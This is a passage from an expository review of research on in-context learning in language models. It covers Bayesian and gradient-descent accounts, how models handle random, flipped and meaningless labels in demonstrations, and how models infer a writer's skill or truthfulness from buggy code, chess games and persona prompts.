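They then trained the networks longer on the same lists. With shorter lists, the extra training made a network rely on its list more. Somewhere between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the effect reversed, and more training brought the network closer to ridge regression. For a smaller network, the reversal came between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. At 2¹⁵ tasks, the larger network had seen each task about 3,900 times in the standard training run, so it had ample opportunity to learn the list.

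Garg and colleagues trained their network on 10,000 functions, fewer than the larger network's threshold, yet it handled new functions well. These results probably don't conflict, because a network below the threshold can come close to ridge regression early in training, before further training moves it away.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network was merely storing an imprecise copy of its list. They built a predictor that replaced each task on the list with a small bell curve, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The network still beat it. The threshold also rose only modestly with the size of the problem, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks with eight coefficients to 2¹⁶ with 32, even though the space of possible tasks grows exponentially and a finite list would cover it less and less well.

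The word "non-Bayesian" in their title means only that, above the threshold, the network does not predict as it would if its prior were its actual training tasks, so its training loss is higher than it could be. But ridge regression is itself Bayesian, with a prior that covers all tasks of the same kind, so the network still behaves as if it had inferred where the list came from. The coin argument and the theorem of Xie and colleagues both assume a perfect fit, but here the network can learn new tasks only because its fit is imperfect.

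It is hard to say how far this applies to language. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody has a clear way to sort a text corpus into tasks, let alone count them.

### Why training would favour the more general answer

Networks don't always memorise the list, even though doing so gives a lower training loss. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that this is because the list takes a lot of capacity to store. They treat training itself as Bayesian inference, with two predictors as the hypotheses. The memorising predictor has the list as its prior, and the generalising predictor has the distribution the list came from.

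In their account, the log odds in favour of memorising are

η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − C.

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. C is the extra complexity of memorising, estimated by compressing the code and data each predictor needs and comparing the file sizes. C grows with the number of tasks because a longer list takes more space. The constants α and γ, and a further exponent β inside C, are fitted to the network's behaviour. The network's prediction is a weighted average of the two predictors, with a weight of 1 / (1 + e^(−η)) on memorising.

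Early in training the complexity term dominates, so the simpler, general solution is favoured. As N grows, evidence for the memorising predictor accumulates until that predictor takes over. This would explain why networks sometimes learn to handle new tasks and later lose the ability, which researchers call transience. Suppose α is 0.5 and γ × ΔL is 0.1. The odds are then even after 160,000 steps if C is 40, and after 640,000 if C is 80. A longer list also makes ΔL smaller, because the two predictors agree more, and this delays the change further.

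Wurgaft and colleagues found that their formula fit real networks very well on linear regression, a classification task, and a version of the coin game in which the network guesses the next ball from an urn with several types of ball. With three constants fitted to each set of 11 training runs, the formula accounted for an average of 97% of the variance in the regression networks' predictions, and it also did well on runs left out of the fitting. It correctly predicted that the time before memorising takes over grows faster than the number of tasks.

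In three of the classification settings the complexity measure failed, and the researchers multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five to make the formula work. With a constant learning rate, networks also tended to stop partway to memorising, which the formula does not predict. Gradually reducing the learning rate could correct this, but the effect was fragile. In regression, it appeared with 500 warm-up steps and disappeared with 5,000. The strategies may also not always simply compete. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a task on which networks end up using a mixture of memory and context, and where one strategy can help another to emerge.

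Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the threshold. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network kept handling new tasks well and kept approaching the generalising predictor. But it approached the memorising predictor even faster, and they expect it would switch to that one with enough training. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller network for two million steps, four times as long as usual, and found no sign of this above their threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues used far fewer tasks and at most 100,000 steps, so their results don't settle what happens with tens of thousands of tasks. Both groups agree that, over any realistic amount of training, a sufficiently varied set of tasks produces a network that can learn new ones.

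### Gradient descent inside the network

None of this explains how a network arrives at its estimate. In the main rival to the Bayesian account, the network runs a learning algorithm on the examples, typically gradient descent, while it processes the prompt. Dai and colleagues proposed this for language models, but the clearest evidence for it comes from regression.

The algorithm is easy to follow on the single example from before. Start with a slope of 0 and repeatedly move it a little in the direction that reduces

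(2.5 − w)² + w²,

which is the squared error plus ridge regression's penalty on large slopes. With a step size of 0.1 the slope goes to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.98, and eventually settles at 1.25. That is exactly the Bayesian answer for the normal prior. A network that ran enough steps of this procedure would be doing gradient descent and computing a posterior mean at the same time.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that a transformer of modest size can carry out one step of gradient descent in a fixed number of layers, and that more layers give more steps. They also showed how a transformer could compute the ridge solution directly, updating it one example at a time. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that a proof that suitable weights exist does not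 mean that training finds them. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) offers evidence that training does find them in simplified transformers trained on simple regression tasks, and that deeper networks use an accelerated variant of gradient descent.

Akyürek and colleagues then tested trained networks. When they added noise to the examples, the network's predictions matched ridge regression with the penalty that Bayes' rule prescribes, σ²/τ², and the match held as they varied the noise and the spread of the coefficients. Without noise, networks with at least eight layers matched least squares, and those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression. Single-layer networks were closest to one step of gradient descent, though the match was not very close.

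They also trained a second, small network to read quantities from the first one's activations, looking for traces of the computation. The sum of the products xⱼyⱼ, which both methods need, became readable around layer 7, and the estimated coefficients around layer 12. We would expect this order if the network computes the coefficients from the sum, but it fits several algorithms equally well. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that the network uses a second-order method rather than gradient descent. Such a method also uses the curvature of the error and so needs far fewer steps.

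The evidence is weaker for pretrained language models. In their survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), Zhou, Li and colleagues describe two critiques. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) found problems with the measures and baselines that Dai and colleagues used. It also found only a weak correlation between in-context learning and gradient descent, and large differences in how information flows through the model. Shen and colleagues objected that most of the support came from networks trained specifically to learn in context, and that the hand-built weights in the proofs have properties that real models' weights lack. They also found that, in realistic settings, in-context learning and gradient descent respond differently to the order of the examples.

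The two accounts largely answer different questions. Akyürek and colleagues borrow the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes and how it computes it. "The posterior mean under a normal prior" describes what the model computes, and "many small corrections to a slope" describes how. Researchers also often can't identify the mechanism from outputs alone. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, prove that adjusting parameters to a context and routing the input according to the context both amount to a form of ridge regression if the loss is squared error, the features are fixed and the last step is linear.

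But each account can also be wrong about the outputs. Gradient descent on the squared error doesn't use a list of training tasks, so it can't explain the networks that Raventós and colleagues trained on 64 tasks or fewer, which had learned their list and selected from it. The single-layer network of Akyürek and colleagues falls well short of ideal inference because it lacks the depth to compute it, so a description of its algorithm is more informative than a description of the ideal.

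### Tasks outside the prior, and priors inside the prompt

A task with a prior of zero still has a posterior of zero, whichever algorithm computes it. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) suggests a way round this for tasks made of familiar parts. Suppose a model had never seen Celsius converted to Fahrenheit but could multiply and add. It could not select the conversion as a known task. But if the prompt laid out a plan, it could select "multiply by 1.8" for the first step and "add 32" for the second, because each of these has a positive prior.

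The drawback is that errors accumulate. If each step independently succeeds 98% of the time, a ten-step plan succeeds about 82% of the time. Tong and colleagues also show that one poorly supported or unstable step can dominate the total error. They assume somebody supplies the plan, so their analysis does not explain how a model would discover one.

They apply similar reasoning to instructions that never accompanied the task in training. In Indian English, "please revert with the numbers" means "please reply with the numbers", but a model that has read a lot of code may connect "revert" with undoing a change. Suppose the word adds 5 nats of evidence for the wrong task and each demonstration adds 1 nat for the right one. After ten demonstrations the right task leads by 5 nats, or about 150 to 1 if the two were equally likely at first. An instruction that appears once, or that the prompt copies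 unchanged into every demonstration, adds a fixed amount of evidence for the wrong task, which the demonstrations can outweigh. If every demonstration has its own odd wording, the evidence for the wrong task can grow as fast as the evidence for the right one. The theory needs an assumption about how a model assigns probabilities to wordings it has never seen with the task, since the training data do not determine this.

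The prior can also come from the prompt. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (*Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, 2026) trained a small transformer on sequences of 20 complete regression problems, each with 50 points, followed by the problem to solve. Within a sequence, the coefficients of every problem were drawn from the same normal distribution, whose mean changed from one sequence to the next. The earlier problems didn't determine the last one's coefficients, but they showed what sort of coefficients to expect.

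In the example with one slope, if the earlier problems suggest that slopes cluster around 2 instead of 0, the best estimate after the point (1, 2.5) rises from 1.25 to 2.25. The trained network made this kind of adjustment. For means within the training range of −8 to 8, its predictions were nearly indistinguishable from those of a much slower statistical method that was given the form of the problem and inferred the mean from the same data. Outside that range, and with few points from the new problem, the network did better than the statistical method. That method's prior ruled out such means altogether, which makes the result less surprising.

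Zhu and colleagues trained their network to do this, with special markers between the problems, so the result is weak evidence about whether a language model uses the early part of an ordinary prompt as a prior for the rest. But it does mean that a network's prior can change while its weights stay fixed.

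## Wrong labels in the examples

Researchers trained the regression networks only on input-output pairs, so they had to use the pairs in the prompt. A language model may not need to. For example, its training data included enough film reviews for it to distinguish positive ones from negative ones, and the demonstrations might only indicate that this is the task. To test this, researchers keep the inputs of the demonstrations and change the labels. They may choose each label at random, flip them all (so that every negative review is labelled "positive"), or use meaningless words, such as "foo" for positive and "bar" for negative.

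These changes help to separate task recognition from task learning, because a model that did only one of the two would respond differently.

| Labels in the demonstrations | Answers with task recognition only | Answers with task learning only |
|---|---|---|
| random | correct | at chance |
| flipped | correct | flipped |
| meaningless but consistent | at chance | correct use of "foo" and "bar" |

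According to *Beyond Prediction*, Pan and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can recognise a task from demonstrations without correct labels, and can separately learn mappings that pretraining did not supply. Most other results fall somewhere between these two cases.

### Swapped labels in recent models

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had two post-trained models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, sort political texts into categories. For reports of political violence in Pakistan, each prompt contained definitions of the categories and, as demonstrations, the 20 labelled reports most similar to the new one. The researchers measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lower when a model gives a label where it doesn't belong or misses it where it does. When they swapped the labels "assassination" and "terrorism" in the demonstrations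 but left the definitions unchanged, F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.46 for Mistral and from 0.81 to 0.43 for Llama. On sentences from party manifestos, where the swap involved only two of 49 labels, Llama's F1 fell by 0.03.

They also tried giving every definition a different label. When the demonstrations kept the old labels, Mistral almost never followed the new scheme, with an F1 of about 0.02. Its F1 rose to between 0.49 and 0.70 once the demonstrations used the new labels too.

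The labels matter a great deal here, but the models may largely have copied them from similar texts rather than learned a rule. Mishra and colleagues also ran a simple program that outputs the most common label among the same retrieved examples. On two of the three tasks, it achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that Mistral got from the demonstrations.

### The 2022 result on random labels

Four years earlier, the best-known result suggested the opposite. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six models, from 774 million weights up to GPT-3, on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. They scored each model in two ways, giving 12 set-ups, and usually put 16 demonstrations in a prompt. Because of limited resources, they tested the two largest models on only six of the datasets.

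The first way of scoring is direct. It picks the label that is most probable after the input, using

P(label | demonstrations, input).

The other, channel scoring, turns each demonstration round so that the label comes first. It picks the label that makes the new input most probable, using

P(input | demonstrations, label).

To classify the review "a smile on your face", direct scoring compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" after the review. Channel scoring compares the probability of the whole review after "positive" with its probability after "negative". By Bayes' rule, both methods give the same answer if the labels are equally common and the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, but a real model's probabilities may not be consistent.

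Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points compared with correct ones, on average 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Other changes lowered them more. Min and colleagues took demonstrations with random labels and replaced the inputs with unrelated news text, which lowered scores by a further 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. When they kept the inputs and used random English words as labels, direct models lost 5 to 16 points, while channel models lost at most 2, presumably because they don't generate labels. Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs, were about as bad as no demonstrations, or worse.

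They concluded that demonstrations show the model what kind of input to expect, which labels are possible and how the text is laid out, while the mapping from inputs to labels comes mostly from pretraining. This is task recognition, and they connect it with Reynolds and McDonell's idea that prompts locate a task. Using more than eight demonstrations hardly helped, whether the labels were correct or random. This is consistent with their conclusion, because a model that was learning the mapping should have kept improving with more correct examples.

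The averages have a weakness, however, because wrong labels can't make a model less accurate if it is already guessing. The researchers report that several of the direct models, including the six-billion-weight GPT-J, were no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets.

### Why a reply found the opposite

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, examined 17 classification datasets separately, mainly with GPT-J and the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX. In their set-up, accuracy fell on average by 0.31 points for every percentage point of labels they made wrong, or about 31 points between all correct and all wrong. The table shows some of their results. SST-2 consists of film reviews, and the medical task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing.

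| Model, dataset and measure | No demonstrations | Correct labels | Random labels | All labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, SST-2, accuracy | 75.5 | 90.3 | 53.6 | 49.4 |
| GPT-NeoX, SST-2, accuracy | 74.5 | 88.3 | 84.9 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J, medical questions, accuracy | 49.5 | 50.9 | 50.4 | 44.9 |
| GPT-J, hate speech, accuracy | 89.5 | 80.5 | 64.0 | 14.0 |
| GPT-J, hate speech, macro-F1 | 47.2 | 47.9 | 44.0 | 12.8 |

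In the first row, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by 37 points, to below its score with no demonstrations. On the medical questions the score fell by only half a point, because GPT-J can't do the task anyway. Yoo and colleagues found that labels generally matter least where the model barely beats guessing. The average effect of random labels over many datasets therefore depends on how many of those datasets the model can handle.

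The choice of measure has a similar effect. Min and colleagues scored classification by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight, however rare the class. On the hate-speech posts, random labels lowered accuracy by 16 points but macro-F1 by only 4. Without demonstrations, GPT-J reached 89.5% accuracy on these posts, apparently by labeling nearly all of them harmless, which would produce its macro-F1 of 47.2.

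Random labels also change how often each label appears. When Yoo and colleagues shuffled the correct labels among the hate-speech demonstrations, which breaks the pairing but keeps the proportions, accuracy was 87.7%, higher than with the correct pairing. Much of the harm from random labels on this dataset must have come from making the rare label look common. Label frequency doesn't explain all the harm from wrong labels, since GPT-J scored only 64.0% with shuffled labels on SST-2, where good and bad reviews are about equally common.

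The model matters too, but the comparison is noisy. GPT-NeoX seems to lose only about 3 points from random labels on SST-2. SST-2 has two possible labels, so a random one is right half the time. Yet when exactly half the labels were right, which is nearly the same condition, GPT-NeoX scored 70.8%, 14 points lower than with random labels. Each score is an average over five draws of demonstrations, with a standard deviation of about 11 points for these two.

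Yoo and colleagues found that wrong labels had a small effect when they used channel scoring, macro-F1 and five of the datasets, and a large effect when they used direct scoring, accuracy and all 17. Their reply seems right to reject the general claim that labels hardly matter. The original finding still supports the narrower claim that demonstrations with bad labels sometimes help, and that some of what they provide does not depend on how inputs are paired with labels.

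### Sixteen labels and Bayes' rule

What a Bayesian should have expected is less obvious. Suppose a task has two labels and there are three hypotheses about the writer. The writer may follow the ordinary rule, which labels good reviews "positive", follow the reversed rule, which labels them "negative", or choose each label by tossing a coin. Suppose also that a writer who follows either rule breaks it by mistake on 10% of the labels.

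Now let 8 of 16 labels be right and 8 wrong. The likelihood is

- 0.9⁸ × 0.1⁸ ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ under the ordinary rule,
- 0.1⁸ × 0.9⁸, the same number, under the reversed rule,
- 0.5¹⁶ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ if the labels are noise.

The demonstrations fit the ordinary rule and the reversed rule equally well, so the choice between them depends on the prior, and any sensible prior gives more weight to the ordinary rule. But noise fits about 3,500 times better than either. With priors of 0.989 for the ordinary rule, 0.001 for the reversed rule and 0.01 for noise, the posterior for noise is 97%.

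This need not hurt accuracy. As with the guesser who wrote random sums, the little probability left on the ordinary rule still makes the correct label more likely, here at about 51%. The small losses that Min and colleagues reported are therefore compatible with Bayesian inference, but equally compatible with a model that never used the pairing. The model's confidence would distinguish the two. A Bayesian model could stay confident with half the labels wrong only if its prior probability for noise was less than 1/3,500 of its prior for the ordinary rule.

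If all 16 labels are wrong, they favour the reversed rule over the ordinary one by a factor of 9¹⁶. Noise supports both labels equally, so it doesn't favour the correct answer here. A Bayesian reasoner will still give the ordinary label only if its prior odds against reversal were more than about 1.9 quadrillion to one, or if it assumes labels carry very little information. With a slip rate of 45% instead of 10%, 16 wrong labels multiply the odds by only about 25.

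Min and colleagues tested demonstrations with only wrong labels. Three of the five classification datasets in that test had only two labels, so making every label wrong meant swapping the two. GPT-J's score fell by nearly 10 points but stayed above its score with no demonstrations. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on few-shot prompts, kept 92% of its improvement from demonstrations.

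MetaICL's indifference to wrong labels has a reasonable Bayesian explanation. Its extra training used ordinary labelled datasets, which presumably contained almost no reversed labels, so it could have learned a prior close to zero for the reversed rule. This explanation is based on the training data rather than on the result it has to explain. It is much harder to defend for a model trained on the web, which contains plenty of sarcasm, mistakes and puzzles. Indifference to wrong labels counts against the Bayesian account if the same model readily adopts a reversed rule in other prompts, because its prior for that rule then can't be so small. It also does so if the model's confidence stays high when the labels are random.

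Demonstrations can also help for reasons that have little to do with inferring a task. In *Robustness of Demonstration-based Learning Under Limited Data Scenario*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to find names in sentences. Adding demonstrations to its inputs raised F1 from 28.7 to 46.3. Demonstrations with wrong labels raised it to 46.2, and strings of random tokens raised it to 41.3. The same might be true of in-context learning, but this experiment doesn't show it because the model was fine-tuned.

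### Flipped labels

Flipped labels are a better test than random ones, because a model that ignores the labels and a model that follows them would give opposite answers. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave up to eight flipped demonstrations to eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. On SST-2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% with eight correct demonstrations and 47.4%, near chance, with eight flipped ones. It would have stayed near 90% if it had ignored the labels and fallen below 10% if it had fully reversed its answers.

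Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot reverse the meaning of labels, and reports that they did so in zero cases. That result is not evidence for the conclusion, because the measure counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which no answer can do. The prompts also explicitly asked for the sentiment of the review, which is evidence that the labels have their ordinary meaning.

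The Bayesian calculation applies fairly directly here, because the model labels 90.4% of these reviews correctly without demonstrations, close to the 90% assumed above. Eight flipped labels multiply the odds for reversal by 9⁸, or 43 million, so an ideal predictor about to switch after eight must have started at about 43 million to one against reversal. One flipped label should then have had no visible effect, and the switch should have been abrupt. But accuracy on the sentiment tasks fell by 5 to 10 points after one flipped label and by more than 40 after eight. A longer list of hypotheses could produce a gradual decline, but adding hypotheses now would be fitting the explanation to the result.

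*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) seems to contradict Krishna Kumar's conclusion. All the models tested, including some with little more than a billion weights, learned flipped labels on some tasks. The results may be compatible, depending on what counts as learning. Krishna Kumar's Llama also got better at giving the flipped labels, from about 10% accuracy with no demonstrations to 53% with eight. Other tasks look harder. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), prompting alone did very badly with "yes" and "no" swapped on a task that asked whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point.

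Model size had looked like the deciding factor in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023), which compared several model families, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Small models ignored flipped labels, while large ones could override the labels' usual meanings. Larger models probably have firmer expectations about what "positive" means, so a weaker prior doesn't explain this. A Bayesian explanation could be that a larger model gets more evidence from each demonstration. For a model that judges 90% of reviews correctly, each flipped label multiplies the odds that the labels are reversed by 9, compared with 1.5 for a model that judges 60% correctly. If the prior odds against reversal are a million to one, the first model needs 7 flipped labels to favor reversal and the second needs 35.

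Wei and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, made models better at learning new mappings from inputs to labels, but increased their reliance on the labels' usual meanings even more. This may partly explain why it was hard to get Krishna Kumar's models, most of them post-trained, to follow flipped labels.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen et al., 2023) reports the finding that is hardest to fit into a simple Bayesian account. LLaMa and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, even when given as many demonstrations as the experiment allowed. Kossen and colleagues concluded that demonstrations cannot fully overcome what a model learned about labels in pretraining. For an ideal predictor the gap should close, because once the reversed rule has nearly all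 the posterior probability, applying it is no harder than applying the ordinary one. If each flipped label favored the reversed rule by a factor of 9, two dozen would overcome a prior of more than 10²² to one against it. Either the models get far less evidence than that from each label, or their updating is not Bayesian in this simple sense.

A Bayesian model with fitted constants can accurately describe how language models respond to flipped labels. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) used one to predict the probability a language model would give to flipped labels for financial news, across different numbers of demonstrations and different amounts of direct interference with the language model's activations. The predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the language model's behavior on data left out of the fitting. The language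 model needed substantially more demonstrations to adopt flipped labels than to adopt a persona, as we would expect if reversed labels have a lower prior. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) also treats the response to flipped and meaningless labels as consistent with Bayesian learning, though consistency alone is weak support.

### Meaningless labels

If the labels are "foo" and "bar", their usual meanings don't help a model, so it can beat chance only by using the pairing of sentences and labels in the examples. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, tested this with up to twelve demonstrations on three base models with 3 to 4 billion weights, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models learned which label went with which class of sentence. In one test with six demonstrations, replacing one sentence with a sentence of the opposite class, while keeping its label, lowered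 the odds of the original answer by a factor of about 18. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class changed the odds by only about 8%.

Wei and colleagues had found this ability mainly in the large models of their time. Gao and Gao examined a one-billion-weight model that never learned the task, so there still seems to be a minimum size, but it is now quite low. Yoo and colleagues had earlier found that consistently replacing the real labels with letters, numbers or random words also gave better results than assigning the real labels at random. Letters and numbers worked better than random words, perhaps because words have misleading associations.

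How much task learning this involves is debatable. The model can already recognize a complaint, so a Bayesian can again describe the task as familiar categories with new names. A new task would need a category the model didn't already have. Wei and colleagues came closer to that with linear classification, in which a weighted sum of numbers in the input determines a meaningless label. Sufficiently large models could do it.

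## Buggy code, chess ratings and personas: inferring who wrote the text

Experiments with changed labels test whether a model infers the task, but the claim that few-shot prompting is inference also covers the writer's competence, beliefs and goals. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) explains why inferring these should help a model predict text. Suppose a text begins by announcing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To predict the rest well, a model needs some idea of what else a person with this belief would say, and facts about rutabagas are little help.

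Andreas claims that a language model, while predicting the next word, sometimes forms a rough and partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text. He also claims that this representation shapes what the model writes, much as a person's intentions shape what they write. He does not claim that the model has beliefs of its own. A model trained on writers who contradict each other has no single set of beliefs.

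The claims need different evidence. If the first is right, cues about the writer in a prompt should shift the model's output, and researchers should be able to read the writer's traits from the model's activations. If the second is right, altering those activations should change the output with the prompt unchanged. A shift in output alone is weaker evidence, because copying from the prompt can also produce one.

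Andreas illustrates both with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article consists of ten propositions by a single author. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles without author labels. A simple classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's activations at the fifth token.

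That is probably about as good as possible. Suppose the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and each token is one proposition. Then an author who believes everything will draw all five propositions from the same set one time in 16, and any reader would misjudge those articles. Authors who believe everything write a third of the encyclopedia, so the best possible accuracy is 1 − 1/48, or 97.9%.

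Andreas then started the network from its average activations on articles by the first type of author, and it wrote that author's propositions 89% of the time. He also describes an older experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. The activity of a single neuron distinguished positive reviews from negative ones with 92% accuracy, and fixing it at either extreme made the network write reviews with the matching sentiment.

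Language models sometimes fail to do this and produce text that no coherent writer would. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a sentence whose writer had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died. In the model's continuation, their mother had always made it for them when they were a child.

### Subtle bugs in the examples

Competence is convenient to study in computer code because researchers can run a program to see whether it works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) tested Codex, a family of OpenAI models made by training GPT models further on public code. The test set had 158 tasks, each with a written description of a function and a set of automatic checks. For 30 of the tasks, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug. Each prompt then showed Codex three other tasks with their solutions, either all correct or all buggy, before the task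 it had to solve.

One of the buggy functions is supposed to list the planets whose orbits lie between two given planets. It works for Jupiter and Neptune but returns nothing for Earth and Mercury, because it only handles pairs in which the first planet is closer to the Sun.

Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Some prompts also contained an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code had bugs, which helped only a little. This small effect is easier to explain if Codex was inferring the writer's skill, because a comment asking for correct code is poor evidence of skill when it follows three functions that don't work. If Codex took the instruction literally, it should have helped a lot, though this is not quite a fair test because Codex wasn't trained to follow instructions.

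Copying is a less natural explanation here than it was for wrong labels. The bugs are in other functions, so Codex can't repeat the mistake about planets in a function that counts vowels. Something more general, such as carelessness, has to carry over from one function to the next.

Buggy examples might also confuse the model if they look nothing like its training data. Chen and colleagues think this is unlikely to be a large factor, because public code contains plenty of poor work and they chose common bugs, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos. Their reply is reasonable, but it doesn't cover every example, because one of the buggy functions, as printed, contains a line that isn't valid Python.

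*Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that larger models wrote more correct code than smaller ones even after buggy examples, but that the gap between their results with clean and buggy examples was wider. It attributes this gap to imitation, since buggy code is usually followed by more buggy code. On a Bayesian account, larger models could also be better at noticing subtle bugs and so get more evidence from them, as they seem to do with flipped labels. But the gap would also grow with size if every model lost the same share of its successes. A model that solves 5% of tasks and loses a fifth of those successes drops by one percentage point, while one that solves 30% and loses the same share drops by six. The share lost would therefore be a better measure of how strongly a model reacts to the bugs.

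Cues about the writer can also improve a model's code. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) preceded coding problems with a prompt that presented the text as a conversation with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. With this prompt, models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights wrote noticeably better code, but smaller ones wrote significantly worse code, possibly because the prompt confused them. The same prompt slightly lowered scores at all sizes on LAMBADA, the passage-completion task, so describing the writer favorably does not always help.

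### Reading a chess player's rating

The Codex experiment shows that the model's behaviour changed, but not what happened inside it. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked inside a much smaller model trained on chess. He trained two networks, one with 25 million weights and one with 50 million, to predict the next character in 16 million games from the website Lichess, each written as a string of moves. He gave them neither the rules of chess nor the players' ratings, yet the larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

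A player's rating is a latent variable that affects every move of the game. Karvonen tested whether the networks estimated it by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input. The probes used activations from the middle of the game to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The best probe on the larger network was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on a network of the same design with random weights. Some of the information is therefore easy to extract from the moves even without training the network, but training raised accuracy by 21 percentage points.

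To change the estimate, he then averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and called the result a skill vector. Adding this vector to the activations during play should make the network predict a stronger player's moves, and subtracting it should make the network predict a weaker player's. The networks played 5,000 games in each condition against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, equivalent to a rating of about 1300. The table gives win rates, counting a draw as half a win.

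| Network and starting position | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Larger, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Subtracting the vector made the network play worse, but this is the least informative result because almost any interference can do that. Karvonen did check that more than 98% of the network's moves remained legal.

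A game that opens with twenty random moves looks like the work of terrible players, so a good predictor should predict more bad play. That would explain why the larger network won so rarely from these positions, and why adding the skill vector multiplied its win rate by 2.6. The network still had some ability that it wasn't using. Karvonen's probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low skill.

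This last figure is less impressive than it looks. The probe had only two possible answers, and Karvonen had trained it on ordinary games. Random openings also differ from human games in more than the players' apparent skill, so the vector might work partly by making the network less sensitive to unfamiliar positions. Openings with blunders typical of weak human players would be a cleaner test.

Still, this is better evidence than the Codex result for the idea that a model continues bad work badly because it has inferred a bad writer. The network learned to estimate players' skill without labels, and changing that estimate changed its play in the expected direction. In games from the normal starting position, the vector helped by only a few points. Karvonen suggests that this is because the average rating in the training games, 1690, was already above the network's own ability, so raising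 the estimate could not make it play much better.

### Truthful and untruthful writers

Playing strength is one number, and every game provides evidence about it. It is less obvious how a language model could learn a trait such as truthfulness, since no source is right about everything and nobody labels sources as truthful. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this is possible because reliable sources resemble each other. They tend to agree on certain facts and may share a formal style. A model can group them into what Joshi and colleagues call a persona and use it to predict what such a source would say about a new topic.

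They tested this on Alpaca, a post-trained model, with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. Before Alpaca had written anything, a probe on its activations could predict whether its answer would be true, with an F1 of about 65%, only somewhat better than guessing. Since the probe had access only to the question, it was probably detecting the question's style or a false assumption in it.

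Next, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others with no factual connection to them. The share of true answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Learning that blood type has no effect on personality doesn't help anyone judge whether a cold day disproves global warming, so something more general than facts must have changed, and the researchers think it was the persona.

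Part of the effect may instead have come from a habit of answering "no", since, according to the paper, many of the questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On 83 misconceptions from another source, where human judges rated the answers, truthful fine-tuning raised the share of true answers only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 31%, so only its effect clearly carried over to the second set of questions.

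Demonstrations can have a similar effect without any change to the weights. Joshi and colleagues found that 20 truthful examples in the prompt made Alpaca substantially more truthful, though ten did not. Andreas describes an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, who introduced TruthfulQA. With an ordinary few-shot prompt, about 38% of answers were true. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. The questions in both prompts were unrelated to the test questions, so the prompts couldn't have supplied the answers.

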